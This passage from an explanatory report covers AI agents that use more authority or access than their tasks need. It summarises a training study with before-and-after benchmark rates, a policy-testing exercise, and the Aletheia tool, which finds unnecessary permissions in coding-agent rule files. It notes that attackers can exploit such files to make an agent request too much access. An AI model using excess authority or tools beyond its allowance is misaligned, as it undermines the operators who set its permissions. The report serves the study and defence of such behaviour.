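Tu and Tu trained a 4-billion-parameter model to use less excess authority. On tasks held back from training, the share of runs in which it finished the task but used excess authority fell from 4.56 to 0.79 percent. The model also completed more tasks, so the drop didn't come from finishing fewer of them.

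The improvement didn't carry over well to unfamiliar tests. On ToolPrivBench, which appears to be the same set of 544 scenarios, the model chose an excessive tool 45.2 percent of the time before training and 45.0 percent after. Training on another 400 tasks, half of them modelled on that benchmark, reduced the rate to 38.1 percent. Tu and Tu conclude that training can supplement permission checks and sandboxes but not replace them.

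### Testing a policy before using it

People and models both do better when something checks their work. While building the dataset for *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan compared the invented company's written policy with sample tasks and found 46 tasks that needed a permission outside their department's limit. Revising the policy and the tasks together reduced this to three. A real company could test its rules the same way, but it would have to change the policy to suit the work, not the other way round.

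Sample tasks mainly reveal missing permissions. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for unnecessary ones in the rule files that coding agents read, which an attacker can use to make an agent request too much access. A model first translates the permissions in a file into a formal language. Aletheia then removes one permission at a time and reruns the task. If the results with and without a permission both pass the functional tests, Aletheia marks it as unnecessary for that task.

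Testing permissions by removing them one at a time can mark two permissions as unnecessary when the agent needs one of them. Suppose an agent can read the same contract in the sales folder and in an archive. It can finish its task if it loses access to one copy, but not both. An administrator would have to remove one permission and then test again.

The method also needs a reliable way to judge the result. Coding tasks often come with tests, but the Acme summary might look complete even with a contract missing. Someone who knew the ten contracts would have to check each version for omissions.
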